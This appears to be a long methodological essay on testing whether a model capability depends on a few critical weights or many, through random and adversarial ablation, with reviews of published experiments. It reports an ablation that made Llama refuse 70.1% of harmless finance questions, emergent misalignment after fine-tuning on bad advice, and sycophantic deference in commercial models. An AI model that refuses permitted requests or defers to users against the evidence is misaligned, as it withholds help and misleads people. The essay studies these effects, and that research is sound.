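| How the pair works | Removed alone | Regression, 10% removed | Regression, 90% removed | Shapley value |
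|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each backs up the other | 0 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| Both are needed | 40 | 36 | 4 | 20 |

The Shapley value assigns each weight half the damage in all three cases, so it identifies the pair but doesn't show how the two weights work together. Fitting a regression separately at low and high removal fractions distinguishes the cases. If a weight's share of the damage grows with the fraction removed, this suggests a backup, because the weight matters more when others are missing. If its share shrinks, other removals may already be enough to destroy the capability.

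### Searching for the worst subset

Random draws show what usually happens, but they may never include a rare combination that does great harm. For example, if ten weights back one another up, there is a 98% chance that none of twenty half-size draws would remove all ten together. There are far too many subsets to test them all.

In an adversarial search, the experimenter looks directly for a subset of weights whose removal damages the capability. The experimenter multiplies each selected weight by a mask between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the weight intact and 0 removes it, then repeatedly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the masks to adjust them in the direction that raises the loss. Without a limit on the total amount removed, the search may remove the whole set. Finally, the experimenter sets every mask to exactly 0 or 1 and measures the damage again, because partly removing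 a weight is a different intervention from removing it completely.

Two recent methods show how much the choice between random and adversarial masks matters. Both split a model into subcomponents and look for the few that it needs for a given input. In the first, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a function to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by a random mask:

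m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 may lose any part of its strength. Training rewards low values of g but penalizes any change in the model's output, so a subcomponent should get a low value only if the model can do without it. In small models whose mechanisms were known in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms with little error.

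Random masks test only a sample of the possible combinations, so Braun and colleagues added adversarial masks, which are chosen to do as much harm as possible. They applied the new method to a language model with 67 million parameters, which gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They found six subcomponents that seemed to explain this prediction. When they kept those six and applied random masks to the rest, the probability rose to 0.969. With adversarial masks, it fell below 0.0005.

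The six subcomponents were enough to produce "her", but not to suppress other parts of the model that made different words more likely. Random masks weaken both the parts that support "her" and those that oppose it, whereas an adversary can keep the opposing parts and remove whatever suppresses them. A larger group of 150 subcomponents did much better, giving "her" a probability of 0.999 under random masks and 0.443 under adversarial ones.

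Passing a random test shows that harmful combinations are uncommon among the draws, but some may still exist. Passing an adversarial test is a stronger guarantee, but it does not prove their absence either, because a longer search may find something worse. Braun and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They do not consider complete resistance to such attacks necessarily desirable, so there is no obvious point at which to stop searching. A report should give the worst damage found, along with the number of steps and separate starting points.

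To check a set of suspected critical weights, the most useful adversarial search leaves them intact and looks for combinations of other weights whose removal damages the capability. If it finds one, the set is incomplete.

### Confirming a candidate

Each of these methods yields a candidate, C, which may be one weight or a small group. The experimenter tests C with two trials, as in the reverse trials described earlier. The first removes only C, and the second keeps C and removes everything else in the selected set. If the first trial lowers performance by nearly the full 40 points and the second barely lowers it, C accounts for the damage. If only the second does damage, C was not the cause. If both do damage or neither does, C interacts with the rest of the set.

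In a network that classifies small colour pictures, Amjad and colleagues found one group of neurons whose removal accounted for the damage and another group that other neurons could replace. In the third hidden layer, removing about 70 of the 250 neurons destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons to destroy that ability, yet 100 of those 250 were enough to preserve full performance. Those 100 would pass the second trial but fail the first, because the other 150 could replace them.

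A candidate that passes both trials still depends on the rest of the network. Bair and colleagues found that removing just the task-specific heads did severe damage, but performance was also poor when they kept those heads and removed most of the others across the network.

Both trials need questions that were not used to find C. The largest of 1,000 damage measurements is probably partly luck, and an adversarial search can overfit to the questions it uses. The experimenter should also measure the preserved capabilities again with only C removed, since Bair and colleagues found some heads whose removal severely harmed many tasks at once.

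## Errors that imitate a result

A damage curve, or the spread between draws, can look like a real result for reasons that have little to do with how a capability depends on the selected weights. Misleading patterns can come from the scoring of the answers, the mix of questions, the location of the removed weights, or the decision to study single weights.

### Scores that distort the loss

Accuracy registers a change only when an answer switches between right and wrong. On a multiple-choice question, call the gap between the log-probability of the right option and that of the best wrong one the *lead*. If removing weights shrinks the lead steadily from 3 to 0.1, accuracy stays the same, and the next small removal makes the answer wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this as

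A = P(Z > τ)

where A is the measured ability, Z an underlying score and τ the threshold for success. Here Z is the lead and τ is 0. A can collapse while Z declines smoothly. Chance adds a floor, because a model that has lost the capability still gets about 25% on four-option questions, and further damage doesn't show. Near 100%, the leads may be so wide that a model can lose much of them before its first error.

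Long answers distort the loss in another way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. If each token is right with probability q and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability

accuracy ≈ q^L

Removal reverses this process. If it lowers per-token accuracy, q, in equal steps from 0.95 to 0.75 to 0.55, accuracy on five-token answers falls from 77% to 24% and then to 5%. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, as it would for a capability with several single points of failure. But the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − q), rises evenly from 0.25 to 1.25 to 2.25.

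When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on four-digit addition by counting token errors, the sudden improvement became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

Later work disputes how far this explanation goes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that a tipping point remained on two multiple-choice tests when continuous metrics replaced accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below their cut-off, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

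In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the results formed a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, and the clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss. The average over seeds still rose fairly smoothly. Changing the metric is therefore a useful check, because it removes some jumps but not all of them.

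A threshold can even make a broadly shared capability look concentrated. Suppose that removing the whole set lowers the lead on every question by 6, and that the effective number of weights is 100. Half-size draws then lower the lead by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If nearly every question starts with a lead very close to 3, about half of the draws leave most answers right and the other half make most wrong. The accuracy results then look like those from a few weights that back one another up.

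The average lead shows the error, because its values form a single cluster. The width of the transition is a second clue. In this example, about 2% of draws fail when 40% of the weights are removed, and about 98% fail when 60% are removed. If the capability depended on four weights that back one another up, 2.6% of draws would fail at 40%, but only 13% would fail at 60%.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report hidden losses of this kind in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They removed whole layers, one at a time, from three language models. While they removed only later layers, the lead could shrink without changing which option the model chose. Once they removed earlier layers too, the lead stayed negative and accuracy collapsed. An experimenter should therefore record both accuracy and the average lead for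 every draw. A shape that appears in only one of them may be a product of the metric.

### Sudden losses that average to a line

Mixing easy and hard questions can do the opposite and make abrupt failures look like a gradual decline. In the following example, the intact model has leads of 0.9, 2.7 and 4.8 on questions A, B and C, and removing a fraction p of the set lowers each lead by 6p.

| Removed fraction | Lead on A | Lead on B | Lead on C | Questions lost |
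|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0% |
| 25% | −0.6 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 50% | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 75% | −3.6 | −1.8 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 90% | −4.5 | −2.7 | −0.6 | 100% |

Each question fails all at once, when 15%, 45% or 80% of the weights have been removed, but the average failure rate rises roughly in proportion to the fraction removed. With a thousand questions whose leads were spread evenly between 0 and 6, the average would rise in a straight line.

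More generally, if removing a fraction p lowers every lead by f(p), then

share of questions lost = share of questions with an intact lead below f(p)

The accuracy curve therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the weights. If f(p) is 6p², which implies strong interactions, the curve is still straight when the share of questions with a lead below m is √(m/6). To separate the two influences, the experimenter can group questions by their lead in the intact model and plot a curve for each group.

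Grouping can also reveal opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels. Among the models with less training compute, performance on hard questions at first got worse with scale while performance on easy ones improved. These trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score barely changed.

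One of the hard questions was which way heat *doesn't* flow. The smaller models assigned an average probability of 18% to the right option and 29% to an option that would be right without the negation. An ablation that weakens a misleading tendency like this could improve some answers while damaging others, and the average would then understate both effects.

### A different critical weight for each question

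A capability can look collective even though each answer depends on only one weight. In the running arithmetic example, removing the whole set makes 400 of 1,000 answers wrong. Suppose 100 weights in the set each support four of those answers, with no overlap. Removing any one of them then causes 0.4 points of damage. Average damage rises in a straight line with the number of weights removed, the damage from random draws of half the set has a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, and the effective number of weights is 100.

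That figure is correct for the test as a whole. But the model may have something closer to 100 separate memorized items, so we can't conclude that it combines 100 weights to solve each problem.

The remedy is to save the result for every question in every draw. A question that depends on one weight fails in about 10% of the draws that remove 10% of the set, 50% of those that remove half, and 90% of those that remove 90%. A question supported by many weights together rarely fails below some removed fraction and nearly always fails above it. With shared support, questions with small leads also fail before those with large leads in almost every draw, whereas with separate critical weights the order changes from draw to draw.

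The same records can show which weight each answer depends on, because the question fails in exactly the draws that remove that weight. Searching 400 questions for matches among 1,000 weights involves about 400,000 comparisons. Twenty half-size draws are no longer quite enough, because about 0.4 accidental matches are expected. Thirty draws reduce that number to about 0.0004.

### Where the removed weights lie

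Two removals of the same size can do very different damage if one of them cuts off a whole unit or layer. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, gives an example from a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Its first layer has only 192 weights, in 64 filters of three weights each. Biswas removed the smallest 80% of the weights from each of five independently trained networks, then briefly retrained the rest.

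| How Biswas removed the weights | Weights left in first layer | Weights left in total | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 192 | 29,120 | 0.542 |
| 80% from every layer | 38 | 5,823 | 0.271 |
| First layer spared, 80% from the others | 192 | 5,977 | 0.529 |
| Smallest 80% across the network | 136 | 5,824 | 0.527 |

Macro-F1 averages the scores of all traffic types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The second and fourth rows differ by one weight in total, but one network lost half its score and the other lost almost none.

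If each weight is removed at random with probability s, a filter with three inputs keeps at least one of them with probability 1 − s³. At s = 0.8 that is 49%, and removing 80% of the weights from every layer did cut off nearly half of the filters. Biswas then kept 96 first-layer weights and changed only their arrangement. The loss was 0.212 when the weights were packed into 32 filters and 0.018 when they were spread over all 64. With only 38 weights left, packing them into 13 filters again did the most harm, raising the loss to 0.475. Giving 38 filters one weight each resulted in a loss of 0.316, which was no better than the 0.271 from ordinary removal by magnitude, which left about 35 filters connected. Biswas attributes this to how little a filter with a single weight can do.

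These results do not measure how large the effect would be under random removal. Biswas chose weights by magnitude and retrained the network, while the random-removal test involves no retraining. Much of the harm arose during the retraining, which left some of the network's stored averages wrong. Recomputing those averages without changing any weights raised macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.502.

The location of the selected weights can still make that test misleading. If three of them are inputs to the same unit, a random draw of half the set removes all three about one time in eight. If the unit fails only when it loses all three, the results form separate clusters, and the experimenter may look for a critical weight when the capability depends on the unit as a whole. This is less likely in a large transformer, where a unit has thousands of inputs and a set of 1,000 weights rarely includes more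 than a few from any one unit.

To check whether the damage depends on where weights are removed, the experimenter can count the weights removed from each layer and unit in each random draw. If the damage does seem to depend on location, the experimenter can copy Biswas's design and compare draws of equal size, some concentrated in a few units and others spread over many. Overall percentages are a poor substitute for these counts because they don't show where the weights were removed. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) describes a model that collapsed as the share removed rose from 64% to 71%, with the additional changes concentrated in two types of module.

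### A model that fails at everything

A test of one capability scores an incoherent answer the same as a wrong one, so a general breakdown can look like the loss of that capability. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) shows a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's output on a logic question after pruning. With 70% of its weights removed, the model repeated a short passage until it reached the length limit. With 80% removed, it repeated a single sentence.

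In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) report a similar confusion in a comparison of methods for locating capabilities. They used each method to pick ten components of Llama-3.2-1B, added noise to them and measured how well the model could still complete a sentence with the right name. Adding noise to the components chosen by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points. But it also raised perplexity from 11.1 to 104 and lowered the average score on 24 kinds of task from 0.50 to 0.04, so the noise had disabled far more than name completion.

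If random removal breaks the model as a whole, the preserved capability collapses in the same draws as the target. Testing the preserved capability reveals this only if a broken model cannot score well on the test. In one of Biswas's comparisons, the pruned network flagged 82.1% of harmless traffic as an attack, up from 32.1%. Its score for separating attacks from harmless traffic still rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, because that score measured only how well it handled attacks. A preserved test should therefore have balanced answers, so that a model giving the same response every time scores no better than chance.

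The pattern of wrong answers can also help explain a low score. Zhao and colleagues partly reset and retrained a small Qwen model 80 times on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions. With one mix, some versions scored near 0% on four-option questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. Shi and colleagues found that models stripped of half their layers kept favouring one option. Counting invalid answers and how often each option is chosen reveals both problems. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options avoids the format problem.

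### Compensation and reversal

After an ablation, the rest of a network can compensate for the removed weights, and this self-repair makes them look less important than they are in the intact model. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) cites earlier work on the *Hydra effect*, in which later layers of a language model changed their behaviour after an ablation and made up for some of the loss. Khemais also cites Gong and others, who found in nine models that backup components, inactive until an ablation, distort gradient-based importance scores.

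However, a removal can be harmless without any self-repair. Suppose two components each add 0.5 to the lead of the right answer. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays right although nothing has compensated. Khemais proves that components like these can look dispensable when removed one at a time but decisive under *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output from a run on a different input. In one small transformer, patching a single component changed the answer in 85% of cases, while ablating the weights behind it left 57% of answers right.

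Measuring the lead helps separate the two explanations. Each removal lowers it by the full 0.5 if nothing compensates, whereas with compensation each single removal lowers it by less and the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses. For a more direct check, the experimenter can repeat an ablation while holding the outputs of later components at their values in the intact model. If this increases the damage, the later components were compensating.

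Removing more weights can also undo the effect of removing fewer. Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value that belonged to a key. In format A the query showed the key itself, and in format B it showed a different key, which the network had to translate back before looking up the value. Khemais then ablated selected directions in the weights of one attention head, first alone and then together with the perceptron in the same layer.

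| What Khemais ablated | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 93% wrong, as if the key needed translating | 96.3% right |
| The head and the perceptron | 99.7% right | 97.7% wrong, as if the key needed no translating |

The larger ablation removed everything the smaller one did and more, yet it restored format A and destroyed format B. The sign of a score determined which of the two readings the network used. The score's magnitude averaged 4.2 over the two formats, and the larger ablation shifted the score by 6.3, enough to reverse its sign. Only one of the five networks trained on this task showed both failures so clearly, although Khemais reports another reversal in a smaller network trained on a different task.

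If an experimenter tested only format A, the damage would appear to vanish as more weights were removed. A test with equal numbers of both formats would give about 50% for both ablations and hide the reversal. Nested draws reveal such cases, because the damage along a single ordering goes down as well as up. Sorting the wrong answers by type then shows whether the model has lost an ability or is applying the wrong rule.

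### The wrong unit

Even a sound experiment on single weights can mislead if the model's computation is organized in some other way. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix in which every weight is 0.01 averages its 100 inputs and sends the result to all 100 outputs. In a random removal test, all 10,000 weights would appear equally important, so the computation would seem to depend on as many weights as possible. But the matrix transmits only one number, the average, and it has just one nonzero entry, equal to 1, when the coordinates are rotated so that one axis corresponds to that average.

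The average is a *direction*, meaning a fixed combination of many inputs or outputs. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it transmits, which here is one. When a capability lies along a few directions that each involve many weights, a test that removes individual weights will necessarily make the capability appear to depend on many weights together.

Fu and colleagues built SCALPEL on the idea that capabilities have this form. They leave each original weight matrix W in place and add a trained correction:

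output = W·x + (α/r) · B·A·x

A and B are thin matrices, r is the rank of the correction and α sets its strength. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with r = 2, A and B together hold 8,192 numbers, but their product can change all 4.2 million weights. Training reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and penalizes large corrections and effects on general text.

In Llama-3.2-1B, rank-2 corrections lowered accuracy by 20 points on translation, 21 on common sense, 43 on name completion, 28 on moral reasoning and 20 on analogies. Perplexity stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, and the general score fell by at most 0.03 from 0.50. Corrections to six models lowered accuracy on common sense by 10 to 38 points.

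These results show that a change along a few directions can disable a capability and leave most others intact. They are weaker evidence that the capability occupies only those directions. Fu and colleagues fixed the rank in advance, and they acknowledge that the subspace they found need not be unique or minimal. A trained correction can also block a capability by adding interference, which zeroing a weight cannot do in the same way. The measurements are also noisy because each task had only 20 to 40 test questions, so a 20-point drop is only four to eight answers. Rank-1 corrections lowered moral reasoning by 44 points but common sense by only 3.

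The experimenter can check whether the choice of unit matters by repeating the random-removal test on directions. If u is a vector of length 1 in the input space of a weight matrix W, replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, removes the matrix's response to input along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The singular value decomposition of W gives a full list of candidate directions. If the effective number is in the thousands for weights but only two or three for directions, the capability depends on many weights together but on only a few directions, so the experimenter needs to name the unit when reporting the result.

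## What has been found in trained models

No one appears to have published a full run of this test on a language model, only experiments that do part of it. Some researchers zeroed a single weight or a whole selected set, some zeroed the part of a selected set that lies in certain layers, and others removed random parts of a network without selecting anything first. These results still narrow down the possibilities, and in one language model they show a strong interaction between weights.

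### Random removal without a set of selected weights

The 2025 study of modular addition is the closest to this test in design, but its networks were tiny and it removed whole neurons rather than individual weights. In two of its clusters, removal did almost no damage, so there was little to attribute to particular neurons.

Brändle and colleagues also removed neurons at random from a fixed group, the output neurons that vote for one class in a logic gate network. The network's design defines this group, so they didn't need an importance score to choose it. Differences between separate random draws would be better evidence of whether a few neurons are critical than the roughness of their curves, which also depends on how many neurons are removed between measurements.

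Morcos and colleagues removed randomly chosen units from whole image networks, so their curves show overall accuracy rather than any single capability. The same is true of the random removals that *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* used as a baseline for ordered removal.

Bair and colleagues made the most use of the differences between random draws, because their regression depends on them. They found that five attention heads could account for much of a model's performance on a task. This suggests that the capability is concentrated in a few heads, but a single head in Llama-3.1-8B has about a million weights. Removing whole heads cannot show whether millions of those weights matter equally or a handful matter a great deal.

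### Single weights that a whole model needs

The clearest cases of dependence on a few critical weights involve a model's general ability. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Yu and others on *super weights*, individual weights whose removal can cripple an entire language model. For example, in the Mistral-7B result from *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removing one weight did nearly all the damage the test could measure, so no random draws are needed to interpret the result.

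The same paper, from July 2026, finds that the effect does not hold in all models and that training only such weights fails. A weight can therefore be indispensable to a finished model without being a good one to train for something new.

A model can have super weights even if removing a random control set does no harm. A random set of 40,000 weights from a model with eight billion has about a five-in-a-million chance of including any particular weight. Matching the control set by magnitude raises that chance if the weight is unusually large, but three control draws would still probably miss it.

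These findings do not establish that one weight can be critical to arithmetic, say, while the rest of the model barely needs it.

### Bands of weights in image classifiers

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* ranks the individual weights of image classifiers by magnitude and tests different bands of the ranking. Across the paper's network designs and datasets, the weights with the largest magnitudes overlapped little with the weights most critical to accuracy, and only a very narrow band at the top of the ranking caused damage that the network could not recover from.

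These two results are compatible if most large weights are unimportant and only removing the very largest does lasting harm. Some bands of small weights also had irregular effects, but only with particular datasets and interventions, and the effects stayed close to those of random removal. The paper treats them as suggestive.

The phrase "narrow band" overstates the evidence for concentration. The researchers removed each band as a whole, and in a network with a million weights, a 10% band contains 100,000 weights. Damage from removing the top band could come from most of those weights or from three of them. The researchers also acknowledge that zeroing the largest 10% of weights and freezing them at zero removes much of the network's capacity. The network may therefore have failed to recover partly because of how much it lost, and not only because of which weights it lost.

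Random removal within the top band would address the first problem. For the second, the experimenter could remove equal numbers of weights from other bands, matched by layer, and give each version the same amount of further training. Immediate damage and recovery would still need separate curves, because a weight may matter greatly at first yet be easy to replace.

### Weights selected for harmful text

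Orgad and colleagues come closer to the question of one capability with the weights they selected for producing harmful text. On the scale from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, used here with requests from the same collection as the selection data, they obtained the following scores:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, ablated | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
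| Harmfulness | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on trivia | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average on reasoning tests | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The small rise in perplexity rules out a super weight like Mistral's among the removed weights, but not a weight that is critical only to harmful text.

The ablation did affect behavior closely related to its target. Llama classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. It declined to answer 70.1% of harmless questions about finance, up from 2.3%. Qwen2.5-14B usually still answered those questions but began with an apology in 73% of cases. If a random draw from this set lowered the harmfulness score, the experimenter would need to check whether the model had lost the ability to write harmful text or had only become more cautious.

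Zeroing the matched random set did almost nothing, but zeroing the next-ranked weights gives some information about how far the capability extends. It reduced harmfulness less than zeroing the selected set did, by a modest margin in Llama and a much larger one in both Qwen models.

In Llama, at least, the capability also depends on weights ranked below the cut-off. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness even though every selected weight was still in place, so no selected weight can be the only one that matters. A few of the selected weights could still account for nearly all of the damage caused by removing that set. The comparison is also less clean in Llama because removing the next-ranked weights harmed instruction-following more than removing the selected ones did.

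#### One mechanism or many separate items

Orgad and colleagues tested whether generating harmful text only appears to depend on many weights together because a model has separate critical weights for each category, such as malware or hate speech. They selected weights using examples of one category, leaving out examples that also belonged to a second category, then removed those weights and measured the effect on the second category. Removing weights chosen for malware substantially reduced hate speech, for example, and they found the same kind of effect between all the pairs they tested.

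Sets selected for different harmful categories overlapped more with one another than with sets selected for trivia. The ablation also reduced harmfulness in other languages, cutting the average harmfulness score on a demanding ten-language test from 0.238 to 0.001 in Llama and from 0.150 to 0.001 in Qwen2.5-14B.

These results are evidence against each request or category having its own critical weight. But they are equally consistent with one shared critical weight and with 40,000 shared weights of equal importance. Saved results for each request would help distinguish these two possibilities, because with one shared critical weight most requests would fail in the same draws.

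The size of the full damage also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included 16 examples of the unwanted behaviour, the ablation did not lower Llama's score, which went from 0.218 to 0.245. With 256 examples, the score fell from 0.425 to 0.239. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 0.02 after the ablation, regardless of the number of examples. A random-removal result from one of these conditions may therefore not hold in another.

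#### What "compression" means here

Orgad and colleagues also call the mechanism compressed, meaning that removing a tiny share of a model's weights prevents it from generating harmful text, with little loss of other abilities. This does not show how the mechanism is distributed among those weights.

The evidence comes from trying many cut-offs and measuring how much each one reduced harmfulness and trivia accuracy. Among settings that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 0.05, the largest reduction in harmfulness was 92.2% in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions and 47.5% in the version without that training. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the reduction rose from 37.1% after the first stage of training to 99.1% after the last.

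Results were less consistent on a harder test. The reduction was 38.5% in the first instruction-trained version of OLMo, but 83.1% and 72.8% in the two later versions. The researchers suspect that a later stage of training causes the deeper separation, but they think a more controlled experiment is needed to establish the cause.

The plots of harmfulness against trivia accuracy also differ from damage curves. A straight line in such a plot means that the two abilities decline together. Each new cut-off also selects a different set of weights, so the plots do not show how damage divides among the weights of any one set.

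#### A capability measured after further training

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on bad advice in one narrow field leads it to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They trained a copy of a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then scored the weights on that copy's answers to 1,000 other prompts, zeroed the selected weights in the original model and trained it on the bad advice.

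The ablated models learned to give the bad advice about as well as intact ones, but misbehaved less in other fields. Removing weights selected with one field often reduced this misbehavior after training on another. Removing a matched random set did not reduce it, and removing the set for harmful text did so only occasionally and by much less.

The paper describes the weights as critical, but the researchers removed each set whole. In Llama, the cut-off for bad medical advice allowed up to 0.01% of the weights, or about 800,000, before the researchers subtracted those needed for ordinary tasks. Random removal would take a lot of compute here because every draw requires a new round of training. It would also measure something slightly different, because training can work around a missing weight. The damage left at the end therefore depends on both what the weight did in the original model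 and how hard it is to replace.

### Removing the selected weights in half of the layers

Orgad and colleagues removed parts of a selected set of weights, but chose the parts by position rather than at random. They took the weights selected for harmful text and zeroed only those within a continuous range of layers, to see whether a short range could reproduce the effect of removing the whole set.

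They began with each half of the layers. A range counted as successful if its score came within 0.05 of the score for the full set, which is about one standard error with their 150 prompts. If neither half succeeded, they tried every other continuous range covering half the layers, and if one of those worked, they searched inside it for a range half as long. In the following results from a demanding version of the harmfulness test, a lower score means more damage:

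| Model | Full set removed | First half | Second half | Best range of half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The two halves together contain the whole set, so they allow the same check as a pair of reverse trials. Let I be the intact score, F the score with the full set removed, and A and B the scores with each half removed. If damage is additive, then

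(I − A) + (I − B) = I − F

and therefore I = A + B − F.

In Llama, removing the selected weights in the first half of the layers lowered the score by 0.26, removing those in the second half had no effect, and removing all of them lowered it by 0.32. For the two separate losses to add up exactly to the combined loss, the intact score would have to be 0.73. It was 0.67, and the gap of 0.06 is about the size of the measurement error. The losses from the two halves therefore roughly add up, and the first half accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

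The damage to Qwen2.5-14B cannot be additive, because that would require an intact score of 1.20 on a scale that ends at 1. The intact model scored 0.64 with different prompts. If its score was similar here, removing the full set caused a loss of about 0.51, while removing either half caused almost no loss.

Qwen2.5-32B would need an intact score of 0.89, compared with 0.66 on the different prompts. Llama's intact scores on the two sets of prompts were 0.67 and 0.79, so estimating the score on one set from the other can be off by more than 0.1. The gap for Qwen2.5-32B is about twice that size, so interaction is the likely explanation, but this is less certain than for the 14-billion-parameter model.

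#### Interactions inside Llama's layers

Testing Llama only in halves misses an interaction that appears at a finer scale. The best range of 16 layers, from layer 2 to layer 17, lowered the score by 0.35. No eight-layer range tested within it lowered the score by more than 0.06.

The larger range consists of layers 2 to 9 and layers 10 to 17. If the search included both, as a complete sweep would, their separate losses add up to at most 0.12, which leaves at least 0.23 of the joint loss unexplained. Chance could explain part of this gap, because the larger range was the best of 17 and its score has an error of about 0.04, but the gap is much too large for chance to explain all of it. Selected weights in different parts of this range probably compensate for one another.

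The Llama results therefore show that one successful additivity check is not enough. A split can give the right total even when weights compensate for one another, if most of those weights are on the same side of the split.

#### Four weights or thousands

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights supporting harmful text are distributed across a broad part of the model. This is reasonable if it means that the weights are spread across layers, but it doesn't imply that the capability depends on many weights, because a few weights in distant layers could produce the same scores.

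Four weights are enough to reproduce the pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. Suppose they form two pairs, and the score drops only when both weights in a pair are removed. The first pair has one weight in layers 15 to 23 and the other in layers 24 to 38, and losing both lowers the score by 0.28. The second pair has one weight in layers 0 to 14 and the other in layers 39 to 47, and losing both lowers the score by 0.23. Each half of the model contains one weight from each pair, so removing the selected weights in only one half has no effect. Removing those in the best range, layers 15 to 38, eliminates the first pair and lowers the score by 0.28. Removing the whole set lowers it by 0.51.

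Thousands of weights can also produce this pattern of damage. Suppose that damage depends only on the share s of relevant weights removed, and equals 0.51 · s^3.7. If each half of the layers holds 50% of the relevant weights, removing either half causes damage of about 0.04. If the middle range of layers holds 85% of them, removing it causes damage of 0.28. Given the uncertainty in the intact model's score, both explanations fit the measurements within error.

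Removing random halves of the selected set would show whether the capability depends on thousands of weights or on the two pairs. If it depends on thousands, each draw would remove about 50% of them and lower performance by about 0.04. If it depends on the two pairs, 56% of draws would leave at least one weight of each pair in place and do no damage, while the other 44% would lower performance by at least 0.23. A difference of this size would be visible even with 150 prompts, and the chance that none of twenty draws would remove a whole pair is about one in 100,000.

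Removing ranges of layers cannot replace these draws, because ranges with equal numbers of layers may contain different numbers of selected weights and always remove neighbouring weights together. The harmfulness score may also have a threshold that makes many small contributions look like backups. More draws at 75% and 90%, scored with a continuous measure as well, would help check this.

The choice of questions also matters because testing on the collection used to select the weights could overstate how much of the capability those weights support. Removing the full set reduced Llama's harmfulness by 48% on the prompts for the layer trials. In the same kind of test on held-out prompts from the selection collection, the best settings reduced it by 82% to 97%, depending on how much trivia accuracy the researchers were willing to give up. The settings may differ between the two results, so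 the gap is not a pure measure of how well the effect carries over to new prompts.

### Weights selected for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues, too, removed all 1,000 of the weights they chose for sycophancy at once, although a set that small makes a full random-removal experiment practical.

Reselecting the weights with new examples kept about 85% of them in Llama and 70% in Qwen. This overlap does not show how many weights matter. A few critical weights would probably rank high every time, but the same overlap would arise if the capability depended mostly on several hundred weights that were selected each time.

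There is better evidence about what the weights do. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is one form of *in-context updating*, in which a model revises its answer in response to new information in the prompt. They gave four recent commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed claims from many sources, not just the user, and did so more often when the source seemed more reliable.

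They then compared models on questions, half of which the model had initially got wrong. For that half, the user's suggestion supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore less sycophantic but also less willing to accept a good correction.

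To reduce sycophancy, the researchers instructed the models not to defer to the user, or altered the internal activity of two open models. Both methods made the models adopt both the user's position and the external source's position less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. The weights selected for the two behaviours also overlapped considerably.

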